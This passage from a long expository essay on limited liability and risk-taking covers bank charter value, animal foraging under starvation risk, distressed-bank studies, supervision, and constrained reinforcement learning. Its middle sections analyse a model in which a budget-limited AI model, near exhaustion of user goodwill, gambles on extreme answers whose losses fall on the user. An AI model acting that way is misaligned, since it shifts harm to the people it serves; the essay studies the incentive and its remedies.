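The first fall in profit changes nothing that a supervisor could see. The second, much smaller fall moves the bank from no risk of failure to an even chance of failing. The switch is sudden here because the bank has only two options, but Suarez proves that it is just as sudden when the bank can choose any level of risk, because the bank still takes either no risk or as much as the regulator allows.

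Suarez uses this result to explain why deposit insurance in the United States, which dates from 1933, seemed to work for so long. Fewer than two banks a year failed in the 1970s, compared with roughly 130 a year from 1982 to 1991. By then, competition had eroded profits, deregulation had widened the range of risks a bank could take, and interest rates were high. In the model, each of these changes brings a bank closer to switching from caution to risk. For example, at an interest rate of 20%, a profit of 5 a year is worth only 25, too little to make the first bank cautious. A whole banking industry can change more gradually because its banks differ in market power.

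The owners' caution also depends on the closure rule. Regulators may prefer to let the owners of an insolvent bank pay in the missing money and keep their charter. Suppose V is 50 and the bank with 105 can take a fair gamble on 145 or 65. If insolvency means closure, the gamble is worth 47.5 to the owners, less than the 55 from playing safe. If they are allowed to rescue the bank, they will pay in 35 after a loss to keep a charter worth 50, which makes the gamble worth 55, the same as playing safe.

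The owners are now indifferent, and a fair gamble that could leave a shortfall larger than V would attract them, since they would walk away from the worst losses. The right to rescue the bank is a fallback of the kind that Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer studied, and their theorem implies that it makes the owners less risk-averse. Suarez proves that banks with this right take the maximum risk if their market power is low enough relative to the interest rate.

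The best-known evidence on charter value comes from Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), which tested whether competition had lowered charter values and so led banks to hold riskier assets and less capital. An earlier version with the same title (1988) used data on 85 large US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by the ratio of market to book value, as *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains, and found that measures of risk had risen as charter values fell.

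In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) later found a similar relationship in bank data from 1986 to 1994. Banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios.

But Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that charter value restrained risk-taking less in the later years of their 1986 to 2003 study period, even though average charter values had risen substantially. They suggest that higher capital and stricter supervision had already removed much of the incentive to gamble. That is plausible, since a bank with little to gain from a gamble does not need a valuable charter to refuse it.

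These studies cannot easily show that charter value causes caution. Efficiency is one source of charter value, and a well-run bank may be both more profitable and more careful. The market-to-book ratio is also an awkward measure of charter value, because a bank's share price includes any benefit its owners get from risking insured deposits. In Suarez's model, looser limits on risk can both make a bank switch to gambling and raise its market value.

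Charter value, or franchise value, may also shrink just when a bank needs its restraining effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force*, written after the bank failures of 2023, suggests that the fear of losing franchise value could discourage risk-taking. But DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024), in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, estimate that franchise value falls when interest rates rise. Higher rates also cause losses elsewhere, so the bank is left with less capital and less future profit to protect.

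### Animals that can starve at any moment

The bird that needs four seeds has a deadline, and only its reserves at dusk matter. McNamara and Houston also review models with no deadline, in which an animal forages continually and dies if its reserves ever reach zero.

In the simplest of these, the animal gains one unit of energy in each time step with probability p, loses one with probability q, and otherwise stays level. If p is larger than q, an animal with reserves of x eventually starves with probability

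(q/p)ˣ

Suppose one feeding option has p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, and a more variable one has p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. Both give an average gain of 0.1 per step.

| Reserves | Eventually starves on the steadier option | On the more variable option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

The steadier option is better at every level of reserves, even one unit from death. Both options increase the animal's reserves on average, so the main danger is a run of bad luck before they build up, which higher variance makes more likely. The animal should even accept a lower average gain for safety. For example, an option with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 yields twice as much on average as the steadier one, but its ratio of q to p is 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the animal is more likely to starve.

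An animal with almost nothing left should be careful if careful feeding can still save it, which is close to the opposite of the popular idea that desperate animals gamble. Gambling can become worthwhile when the safe option leads to death anyway. That happens near dusk for a bird that is short of food, and it can also happen without a deadline if every option loses energy on average.

McNamara and Houston give death rates for an animal in such a place, where it can store up to 20 units and has two options with the same negative average. The figures are deaths per 10,000 animals per time step, once the rate has settled.

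| Average change per step | Only the steadier option (variance 0.1) | Only the more variable option (variance 0.9) | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 27.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| −0.04 | 90.9 | 51.6 | 29.4 |

An animal restricted to one option does better with the steadier one when food is slightly too scarce, and with the variable one when food is scarcer still. In both cases, an animal that can switch does much better than one that can't, by choosing the steadier option when its reserves are high and the variable one when they are low.

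If snow or a predator sometimes stops an animal from feeding, the most dangerous level of reserves may be one that is enough for now but too little to outlast an interruption. McNamara and Houston describe a model by Barnard and colleagues in which the animal should play safe when its reserves are very low, gamble when they are somewhat higher, and play safe again when they are high. The result depends on how long interruptions last. If they are equally likely to end at every moment, the animal should play safe at every level of reserves.

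The value of surviving also depends on what the animal can do if it survives. In another of the models, food that the animal cannot store goes straight into producing young. If the animal gains energy on average and can die only from starvation, it should avoid risk at all levels of reserves. If it may also die from predators or accidents, it should still be cautious when its reserves are low but gamble when they are high, because a lucky meal then produces young immediately. Greater danger makes the animal's future worth less, so it should gamble over a wider range of reserves.

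### Survival and liability in one equation

The model by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which an artificial agent must stop once its budget reaches zero, contains both motives. The agent has a fixed number of rounds. If it has a budget b and its action produces a reward R, the budget becomes

b + max(−b, R)

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call max(−b, R) the clipped reward, and show that the value of having a budget b in round t is

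v(b, t) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v(b′, t + 1)

where the sum runs over every budget b′ above zero that the agent might have next. The first term is where limited liability enters, since it leaves out losses beyond the budget. The second is the continuation value, and an agent that goes bust gets none of it.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. The user leaves when that goodwill runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one.

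| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Clipped average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

If this is the last exchange, the assistant should give the extreme answer at any budget below 50, even though that answer has the worse average of the two real answers and could upset the user badly. The extreme answer's advantage over the moderate one is largest, at 1.5, when the budget is 20. It shrinks to about 0.5 as the budget approaches zero, because an agent with almost no budget left avoids nearly all of the loss from either answer.

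Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove how an agent acts in three situations. An agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest average reward. The budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which it could go bust. An agent with a small budget and a long future takes the action most likely to keep it alive, provided that this action is sufficiently safer than the others. An agent with a small budget near the end takes the action that offers the largest gain from good outcomes. In the example, these three actions are the moderate answer, asking for detail, and the extreme answer, respectively.

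The theorems give sufficient conditions for each kind of behaviour, but they do not cover every case in between. The argument that a long future makes a poor agent cautious is also partly informal. It assumes that the agent can escape from a low budget within a few rounds and then play normally. The assistant can do this by asking for detail, which never loses goodwill. If every action risked ruin, a poor agent's future would remain worth much less than a rich agent's, and a slightly safer action might not be worth what the agent gives up to take it.

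The third result uses "risk-seeking" in a special sense defined by Jarne Ornia and colleagues. For each action, they multiply the average of its non-negative rewards by the chance of getting one, and they call the action with the highest product risk-seeking. By this definition, taking 10 for certain is more risk-seeking than an even chance of 12 or −10, since the products are 10 and 6. In the assistant example, the extreme answer is risk-seeking in the ordinary sense too, because it has a lower average reward than the moderate one and a much larger variance.

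### The coin game, solved backwards

A simpler example from the same paper shows how the number of rounds changes the best choice. An agent starts with a budget of 1 and picks one of two coins in each round. The sure coin adds 1 to the budget. The risky coin adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability, so its average effect is zero. The agent wants the highest average final budget, and play ends if the budget reaches zero.

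Solving such a game starts with the last round. With a budget b of 10 or less, the risky coin leaves b + 10 or nothing, an average of (b + 10)/2, and the sure coin leaves b + 1. The risky coin has the higher average when b is below 8, so an agent that has 1 should gamble, for an average of 5.5 instead of 2.

In a three-round game, the agent will have either 2 or 11 after the first round, if it has anything.

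- With 2 and two rounds left, it can take the sure coin and then gamble, or gamble and then take the sure coin. Either way it has an even chance of 13 or nothing, an average of 6.5.
- With 11 and two rounds left, two sure coins give 13. If it gambles and wins, it has 21 and then takes the sure coin to reach 22. If it loses, it has 1 left and gambles again, for an average of 5.5. Gambling is therefore worth (22 + 5.5)/2 = 13.75.

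Starting with the sure coin is worth 6.5. Starting with the risky coin gives an even chance of reaching a position worth 13.75, so it is worth 6.875, which is better.

The difference is small because the agent gambles at some point in both plans. Gambling first is better because an early win allows a second gamble. If the second gamble fails, the agent still has 1 left to gamble in the last round, where it would bear only 1 of a possible loss of 10.

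This best plan leaves the agent with nothing 62.5% of the time, and when that happens, someone else has to cover the other 9. Counting those losses lowers the plan's average result from 6.875 to 1.25, whereas taking three sure coins would have given 4.

The same method gives the value of each first move in longer games:

| Rounds | Risky coin first | Sure coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
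| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 7.72 | 7.63 |
| 6 | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |

With ten rounds, an agent that wins the first gamble has 11 coins and can add nine sure ones to reach 20, but it wins only half the time, so gambling first is worth 10 coins on average. If it takes the sure coin every round instead, it goes from 1 coin to 11.

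The rule for the bank explains why the sure coin becomes the better choice at nine rounds. With a budget of 1, the risky coin's clipped average is 4.5, which is 3.5 more than the sure coin pays. But the risky coin also gives the agent an even chance of losing its future, which is worth at least 1 for each remaining round. With eight rounds, seven remain after the first, and half of seven is 3.5, which equals the risky coin's extra gain. With nine rounds, eight remain, so the expected loss is at least 4 and exceeds that gain.

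### Three remedies

Suppose a designer wants the agent to avoid the risky coin because someone else bears the losses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that increasing the penalty for losing is ineffective. In the last round, an agent with a budget of 1 loses 1 whether the stated penalty is 10 or 1,000.

Their conclusion is slightly too strong for earlier rounds. With three rounds and a penalty of 1,000, an agent that had won the first gamble would have 11 to lose and would stop gambling. Its position would then be worth 13 instead of 13.75, and the value of gambling first would drop to 6.5, the same as taking the sure coin. A heavier penalty can therefore affect an agent that expects to have something to lose later, though here it only produces a tie.

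A second remedy is to reward a safer alternative. In the last round, an agent with a budget of 1 will choose the sure coin only if it yields more than 4.5. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a large enough reward always works if the safer alternative shares no outcomes with the action the designer wants to prevent. The two coins meet this condition. So do asking for detail and giving the extreme answer, but the moderate and extreme answers do not, because both can satisfy the user. A bonus for satisfaction would raise the expected reward of the extreme answer more, because it satisfies the user more often.

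Without the option of asking for detail, the designer could still rule out the extreme answer at low budgets by rewarding the assistant for leaving the user mildly dissatisfied, which only the moderate answer can do. This contradicts Jarne Ornia and colleagues' claim that no change to the rewards would work, though hardly anyone would want such an assistant. Sensible bonuses can also backfire. If the agent receives extra reward for caution only while its budget is low, it has a reason to keep its budget low.

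The third remedy is to make the agent plan for a longer future. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra rounds needed are roughly proportional to the value of the agent's current position divided by the safer action's survival advantage, so a small advantage requires a much longer horizon. In the coin game, where the sure coin removes a 50% chance of ruin, nine rounds are enough. The assistant stops giving the extreme answer at low budgets only once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

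But a longer horizon may only postpone the gamble. Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that no rational agent would pick the risky coin with ten or more rounds, which is true of the first round but not always of later ones. In a twelve-round game, the best plan is to take ten sure coins and then gamble with 11 in hand and two rounds left, for an average of 13.75 instead of 13. Games of thirteen, fourteen and fifteen rounds have similar late gambles. These disappear from sixteen rounds on, because an agent that takes the sure coin each time then has at least 14 before the last rounds, when it might otherwise gamble, and with 14 or more it never gains by gambling.

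A long horizon can also make an agent too careful. The assistant with little goodwill may keep asking for detail for many rounds when the user would have preferred an answer. This drawback cannot appear in the coin game, because the sure coin is both safer and better on average.

All three remedies assume that the agent's losses are clipped. The law limits what a bank's owners can lose, but a software designer can often decide what the agent's reward includes. If the designer records the full loss of 10 even when the agent has only 1, gambling first and then taking two sure coins brings an average reward of 1, while taking three sure coins brings 3, so the agent has no reason to gamble. This works only if the designer can measure losses that occur after the agent has stopped, which is difficult when a user leaves.

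### Agents that do not know the odds or cannot plan

The model assumes that the agent knows the probability of every outcome, plans perfectly to the end, and has only one kind of resource. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

In the three-round coin game, a small error about the odds could change when the agent gambles, but it would take a large one to stop the agent from gambling altogether. If the agent believes the risky coin wins 46% of the time instead of 50%, gambling first loses its advantage and the two first moves are tied. They stay tied until the believed chance drops below about 31%, because above that level an agent that starts with the sure coin still plans to gamble later.

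An agent that has to learn the odds faces a bigger problem. With a budget of 1, it can lose on the risky coin only once, so it cannot estimate the chance of losing by repeated trials within one game. If it learns over many games, it can find out how often the coin loses, but it will always experience a loss as −1 when it starts with 1. It could learn the best policy for itself without ever learning how much its losses harm others.

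Imperfect planning can make the agent more or less cautious. Suppose it looks only one round ahead but understands that it cannot lose more than it has. It will gamble at the start of the ten-round game, where a perfect planner would not. This mistake lowers the agent's average result only from 11 to 10, but if the losses it leaves to others also count, the average falls to 5.5.

An agent that overlooks its limited liability makes the opposite mistake. It compares an average of 0 with a certain 1 and always takes the sure coin, as some language models did when Jarne Ornia and colleagues told them to answer quickly. In the three-round game, that agent ends with 4 instead of an average of 6.875, so it does worse at its task, but whoever has to cover the losses is better off. Better planning could therefore make an agent more cautious in a long game and more willing to gamble in a short one.

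## Do distressed banks gamble?

Much of the belief that failing banks gamble comes from the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used savers' deposits to make long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open, and deposit insurance gave savers little reason to withdraw their money. The owners of these thrifts were in the same position as the owners of the bank with assets of 95 and deposits of 100. Ben-David and colleagues count 1,351 failures of banks and thrifts in the three worst years, 1988 to 1990.

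In 1997, Benston and Kaufman described "zombie" thrifts that paid above-market rates to attract deposits and charged below-market rates on loans, which made it hard for solvent competitors to earn a profit. The belief that such thrifts had been gambling was an explicit motive for the 1991 law on early intervention. But high deposit rates are weak evidence of gambling, because an institution that is losing depositors may have to pay more just to keep the rest.

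The largest recent studies of troubled US institutions cover commercial banks but not thrifts. Their evidence on how distressed banks usually behave therefore doesn't rule out gambling by thrifts in the 1980s.

### What distressed banks did next

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019, revised 2020) covers 15,915 US commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. Both decades included a crisis.

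They counted a bank as distressed in any quarter when two measures were both in the lowest tenth for the period. One was the capital ratio, which is the owners' equity divided by total assets. The other was the bank Z-score, calculated over four quarters:

Z = (average return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

Z is the number of standard deviations by which returns would have to fall to wipe out the bank's capital, so a higher Z means a safer bank. It resembles the foraging ratio (m − R)/s, with insolvency as the threshold. About 4% of the observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. The average failure rate was about 2%, but distressed banks were 21 to 23 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years.

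These banks took on less risk and raised capital, the opposite of what we would expect if the temptation to gamble dominated. The table shows how they changed over the following year, relative to other banks at the same time. The last column is for banks that received no money from the government's 2008 rescue programme (TARP).

| | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014, outside the crisis | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
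| Capital ratio | +0.8 points | +0.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Total assets | −8.3% | −7.7% | −11.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −7.9% | −9.5% |
| Deposits | −9.3% | −9.5% | −12.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −5.6% | −7.4% |

Distressed banks also closed branches and cut dividends by about a quarter. Their deposit rates fell by nearly 3% relative to those of other banks, for example from 5% to about 4.87%, whereas Benston and Kaufman's zombie thrifts had raised their deposit rates.

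The two versions of the paper report the rise in capital differently, but their underlying estimates are nearly the same. The introduction to the 2019 version gives 0.80 percentage points for the first period and 0.55 for the second, while the 2020 version gives about 0.80 outside a crisis. In the second period, capital rose by 0.8 points outside the crisis and 0.3 during it, and 0.55 is the average for the whole decade.

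A rise of 0.8 points is large for these banks, whose capital averaged 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. They were losing an average of about 7% of their equity each quarter. At that rate, a bank that started with capital of 4.3% and did nothing would have had about 3.2% after a year.

The banks varied widely around these averages, though. In the first period, the median distressed bank roughly broke even, and at least nine in ten issued no new shares in a given quarter. Most of the new capital came from parent companies, but under the option argument, owners have little reason to put money into a troubled bank if it is insolvent.

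But the typical distressed bank was solvent, at least according to its accounts. With capital of 4.3% to 5.7%, it had assets of about 105 for every 100 it owed. Its owners still had something to lose, and avoiding risk could save the bank. Owners should be cautious then if the bank's future is valuable to them, so the study is a better test of how banks behave as they approach insolvency than of how they behave once insolvent.

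The falls in assets and loans are also smaller than they look, because they are measured relative to other banks. The average bank's assets grew by about 6% a year in both periods, so a distressed bank that otherwise resembled it would have shrunk by only about 2% outside a crisis. Most of the measured fall was growth that the bank gave up. Still, a bank that wanted to gamble with insured deposits would presumably have tried to grow.

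### Could the averages hide gambling?

These results include only banks that were still open a year after they became distressed. If banks that gambled usually failed within the year, the survivors would make distressed banks look more cautious than they were. A bank that gambled and won would also have a higher capital ratio, but winning would not lead it to cut its staff and lending.

Ben-David and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first repeated the analysis over a single quarter, during which few banks fail. The estimates were noisier but about as large as the annual results would imply. They then looked at the banks that later failed. These banks generally cut their assets and liabilities even more than the survivors did, and they stopped paying dividends. Their capital ratios fell sharply because they made large losses and most of them raised no new equity.

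The first period had two exceptions. Distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived, and banks within two quarters of failure reduced their equity. So some commercial banks may have behaved like the zombie thrifts of those years, although they may only have been trying to keep their depositors.

The evidence on risk is weaker than the evidence on capital. Distressed banks' Z-scores more than doubled in a year and their earnings became steadier, but some of this would have happened anyway. Suppose a bank with capital of 5% earns 0.2% of its assets in each of three quarters and loses 1.8% in the fourth. Its Z-score is about 5. If it earns 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.3% over the next four quarters and still has capital of 5%, its Z-score rises to about 64. The score rises because the bad quarter has dropped out of the calculation, and the bank may hold the same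 kinds of loans as before.

This is regression to the mean, and Ben-David and colleagues tried to account for it in their analysis of balance sheets by controlling for earlier changes. In the second period, they also compared each bank with its own average over the previous five years, which made the reduction in debt look even larger. Their main regressions for Z-scores and earnings had no such control, but both measures kept improving in the second year after distress, which a single bad quarter cannot easily explain.

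Another measure was the change in risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily. These fell by about 7% of the bank's initial total assets, relative to other banks. Total assets fell by a similar amount, so much of the drop may have come from the bank shrinking. A bank that sells a tenth of everything it owns reduces its risk-weighted assets by a tenth without making the rest any safer.

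The share of loans that borrowers were repaying on schedule rose by half a percentage point in the first period and did not clearly change in the second. This measure can't detect the renewal of bad loans that Bruche and Llobet describe, because each renewal makes the bank's loans look healthier.

Ben-David and colleagues think it unlikely that the average bank was increasing its hidden risks while reducing the visible ones, because it would have had to deceive its business partners and evade every measure in the study. They also found that loans to banks' own executives fell. That is useful evidence about insiders, but it does not rule out that banks renewed bad loans to outsiders.

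For banks with publicly traded shares, Ben-David and colleagues also tried defining distress by the market value of equity instead of its book value. The rise in capital was then no longer statistically significant. They point out that this definition classed a large share of banks as distressed during the crisis, so it may not have picked out the weakest ones. But share prices can reflect losses that a bank has not yet admitted, and banks with such losses are the most likely to be insolvent while appearing solvent.

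Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen studied publicly traded US banks from 1993 to 2014 and found that banks tended to make their assets riskier after their share prices slumped. But a fall in the share price is an ambiguous sign of distress, because investors may also sell when they expect a bank to take bad risks. Ben-David and colleagues also object that the study did not directly compare distressed banks with others.

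Ben-David and colleagues give three reasons why moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when others would bear the losses, may still operate. Some distressed banks may gamble even though the average one does not. The average bank might have reduced its risk further if it had borne all its losses. And banks may take risks that do not show up in their accounts. Evidence from New England, where bankers took more risk when the law protected more of their property, supports the second point. It suggests that limited liability encourages risk-taking, even if other pressures usually outweigh it.

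Studies of other troubled companies mostly agree. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Bidder, Krainer and Shapiro found that banks with large losses after the 2014 fall in oil prices reduced their debt, and Kirti found that insurers hit hard by the 2008 crisis reduced their risk. DeAngelo, Gonçalves and Stulz found that companies outside finance usually had quite low debt within five or six years of its peak. But many of those companies left the stock market at or soon after the peak, so survivorship is a bigger problem in that study. Eisenberg, however, found evidence that distressed firms increase their risk.

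### Iceland and Italy

The clearest suspicious behaviour was in Iceland. Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after financial markets seized up in August 2007. Ben-David and colleagues mention one case in which shareholders who had become a bank's largest borrowers defaulted, then offered the bank's own shares as collateral to stop it from seizing their other property. The bank later collapsed. A bank's own shares are poor collateral for its loans because they become worthless when the bank most needs the money.

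Such refinancing made the banks riskier, but the owners may not have been betting on a recovery. An owner who borrows from a failing bank and never repays gains whether or not the bank survives, which is closer to taking money out of the bank than to gambling for resurrection. The loans to other large borrowers look more like gambling, because the banks needed those borrowers to recover.

Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had fallen steeply and found that about a third recovered. The banks that recovered were those that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. If the others kept lending to them in the hope of a rebound, the gamble generally failed.

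But the other banks may not have been gambling. A bank whose best customers are all in trouble may be unable to stop lending to them without forcing them into default, and might have failed under any policy. The Italian evidence therefore shows which policy went with recovery more clearly than why banks chose it. It also suggests that distressed banks had a real alternative to gambling, which the simplest example of an insolvent bank leaves out.

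### Silicon Valley Bank's missing hedges

A bank can also gamble by failing to protect itself. In 2022 the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply, which reduced the value of the long-term bonds and loans that banks already held. Banks can hedge against this loss with interest rate swaps and other derivatives that pay out when rates rise. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that US banks had hedged only about 6% of their assets this way.

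Among 62 banks that disclosed the duration of their assets, the average was 4.6, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced the assets' value by about 4.6%. A two-point rise would reduce it by about 9.2%, enough to make a bank with 9% capital insolvent at market prices.

Riskier banks reduced their hedging as their losses grew. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and 0.4% a year later. Granja and colleagues speculate that some weak banks were gambling for resurrection. Without hedges, the owners would gain more if interest rates fell, while the deposit insurer might bear much of the loss if rates kept rising.

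Dropping a fairly priced hedge is risk-seeking, since it makes outcomes more variable without raising their average. But a bank might do it for other reasons. The hedges had become valuable as rates rose, so selling them would have turned a gain on paper into cash. A bank with disappointing profits might want that cash whatever it thought about risk. Its managers might also have believed that rates were about to fall. That would have been a bad forecast, but it would explain the decision without limited liability.

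Alternatively, managers may have believed their deposits already protected them. A bank that pays little interest on deposits can earn more from them when market rates rise, which may offset losses on its bonds. DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel estimate that franchise value falls when rates rise, which casts doubt on that belief, but managers could still have held it.

Riskier banks in particular cut their hedging, which fits the gambling explanation better than a forecast that all banks shared. But weak banks probably also had the greatest need for cash or reported profit, and they may have sold their hedges for that reason instead. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would need to know how managers expected interest rates to move and whether they would have kept the hedges if selling them had brought no immediate gain.

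Silicon Valley Bank had taken most of this risk before 2022 and would have been badly exposed even if it had kept every hedge. The unhedged share of its securities rose from 88% to 99.6%, which increased its exposure by about 13% if the portfolio stayed the same size.

Banks did much more to keep losses out of their accounts. Under US accounting rules, a bank that classifies a bond as "held to maturity" does not have to report a fall in its market value. Banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category during 2021 and 2022, and Granja and colleagues estimate that this let them avoid reporting $175 billion in losses. Only 1% of banks that got less than a fifth of their funding from uninsured deposits reclassified securities, compared with over 10% of banks that got more than half of their funding that way.

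Reclassifying a bond doesn't change its risk, but it can let a weak bank stay open and keep a bet it has already made, much as renewing a bad loan does. A study that looks only for new risks in the accounts of distressed banks would miss this kind of gambling.

### Whether the risk came before the distress

Banks usually shrink once they are in distress, so the ones that fail probably take their ruinous risks earlier, while they are still growing. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses balance sheets from most US commercial banks between 1863 and 2024, including more than 5,000 that failed. On average, a failing bank's assets grew 34% after inflation from ten to three years before it failed, then shrank over the last two years. Most of the growth was in loans, and in the modern data real estate lending grew fastest.

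Growth of 34% over seven years is only about 4% a year, and the figure comes from failing banks alone, so it does not show that they grew unusually fast. When Correia and colleagues compared banks by growth rate, both the fastest-growing banks and those that had contracted most were at high risk of failing three to five years later. The slowest-growing banks were at the highest risk of failing within a year.

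Losses became visible after the growth. In the modern data, which start in 1959, the share of loans in default rose by about 10 percentage points over a failing bank's last five years, while its capital ratio fell by about 8 points. This sequence helps explain why distressed banks look cautious. By the time a bank has little capital and erratic earnings, it has usually already made many of its worst loans and is left deciding how to deal with them.

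Correia and colleagues suggest that lenders may grow too optimistic about the risk of default. Limited liability could also have made risky growth attractive while the banks were sound, because the owners' option is valuable then too. Neither explanation involves gambling for resurrection, because the banks were not yet in distress. Assets rose and fell in the same way before the United States had federal deposit insurance, though on a smaller scale. Insurance may have encouraged bigger booms, but banking changed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

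Failing banks could still have gambled during the roughly two years when they were expanding despite mounting losses. On average, their bad loans were rising from about five years before failure, while their assets kept growing until about three years before. Insured deposits also flowed into these banks during their last five years, so insured savers did little to stop them.

This could be gambling, or managers who still believed in their loans may have been slow to recognize a problem. Averages cannot show which explanation is right, because some banks may have stopped growing as soon as their losses appeared while others kept growing. Total assets were shrinking over the last two years, so new insured deposits must have replaced other funding rather than financed overall growth.

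### How far supervisors restrain gambling

Distressed banks may be cautious because supervisors force them to be. A 1991 US law, FDICIA, introduced "prompt corrective action", a set of restrictions that apply when a bank's capital falls too low. An undercapitalised bank cannot pay dividends or take deposits through brokers, and it must have a plan for restoring its capital.

Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks increased their capital by over 50% more in the early 1990s, after the law took effect, than before. But the law was also in force from 2005 to 2014, when the increase was no larger than in the 1980s. Other changes, such as new international capital standards, may therefore explain the jump in the early 1990s. Distressed banks also rebuilt their capital before 1991, so they did not need this particular law to make them do so.

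Ben-David and colleagues then excluded the banks that the law directly restricted in the second period, and their findings barely changed. This shows that the restrictions themselves did not produce the average result, but the law could still have had an effect, because a bank might raise capital early to avoid the restrictions. To measure that deterrent effect, researchers would need similar banks that did not face the threat of restrictions.

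*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses a comparison that is closer to a randomized experiment. Before the 2008 crisis, state and federal examiners took turns inspecting some banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners are generally stricter, and because of the schedule, whether a bank faced a strict or a lenient examiner early in the crisis was close to chance. At the end of 2007, the two groups of banks had similar capital, bad loans and supervisory ratings.

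Stricter supervision made a bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average chance of 3.4%. Among the banks that did fail, it brought closure forward by about 432 days. It also reduced the cost of a failure to the deposit insurance fund by about 9 cents per dollar of the bank's assets, from an average of 22 cents. That last estimate rests on only 116 failures and is not very precise.

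Closing an insolvent bank sooner gives it less time to gamble, and Correia and colleagues list less gambling as one possible reason that failures cost less on average under strict supervision. They also list more accurate accounts and the closure of banks that were healthier to begin with. If strict supervisors close healthier banks, the average failure costs less even if no bank changes its behavior. Because more banks fail under strict supervision, a lower cost per failure does not necessarily mean a lower total cost.

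Stricter supervision reduced dividends, the simplest way for owners to take money out of a weak bank. It also forced banks to admit more of their losses, which makes it harder to hide a bad position in renewed loans or a falling bond portfolio. Consistent with this, Granja and colleagues found that banks with state as well as national supervisors were more likely to reclassify their securities in 2021 and 2022.

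Between 2008 and 2013, loans grew by about 6 percentage points less at the strictly supervised banks. Part of the difference may have been bad loans that the banks would otherwise have renewed, but Correia and colleagues think that sound borrowers probably lost credit too, because the banks also closed branches and lent less to businesses.

Supervisors rarely used prompt corrective action, even against banks that went on to fail. They relied more on other enforcement actions, closer inspection and finally closure. They were very good at recognising banks that were about to fail, but much worse at predicting trouble several years ahead. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted failures in data not used to fit the model. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

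| Information used, along with the bank's age | Failure within a year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Solvency and funding | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Loan growth | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Four or five years before a bank failed, its loan growth predicted the failure better than its supervisors' ratings did. Failing banks were typically still expanding then, and often had enough capital to satisfy a rule like prompt corrective action. Early intervention can stop a bank from taking a last desperate gamble, but a supervisor who waits for capital to fall will usually act after the bank has made the loans that cause it to fail.

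## How limits on average cost, breach probability and tail cost treat the same gamble

The designer of a computer program can build a limit on cost into the problem the program learns to solve. Designers usually limit the average cost, but they can also limit the probability of a very costly outcome or the average cost of the worst outcomes. When a program has nearly used up its permitted cost, one of these limits can lead it to take a gamble that another would lead it to refuse.

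### A limit on average cost

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action. If R is the total reward from an episode and C is its total cost, the program should

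maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost the designer will accept. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Altman showed that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is a best policy that looks only at the current state, though it may have to pick its actions at random.

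Suppose the limit is 25 and the program has two policies. A safe policy earns a reward of 10 at no cost, and a reckless one earns 30 at a cost of 100. If the program is reckless in a share w of episodes, its average reward is 10 + 20w and its average cost is 100w. The best share is 25%, which uses the whole allowance and earns an average of 15. Three quarters of the episodes then cost nothing and the rest cost four times the limit. (Kushwaha and colleagues link the need for randomness to having several constraints, but one is enough here.)

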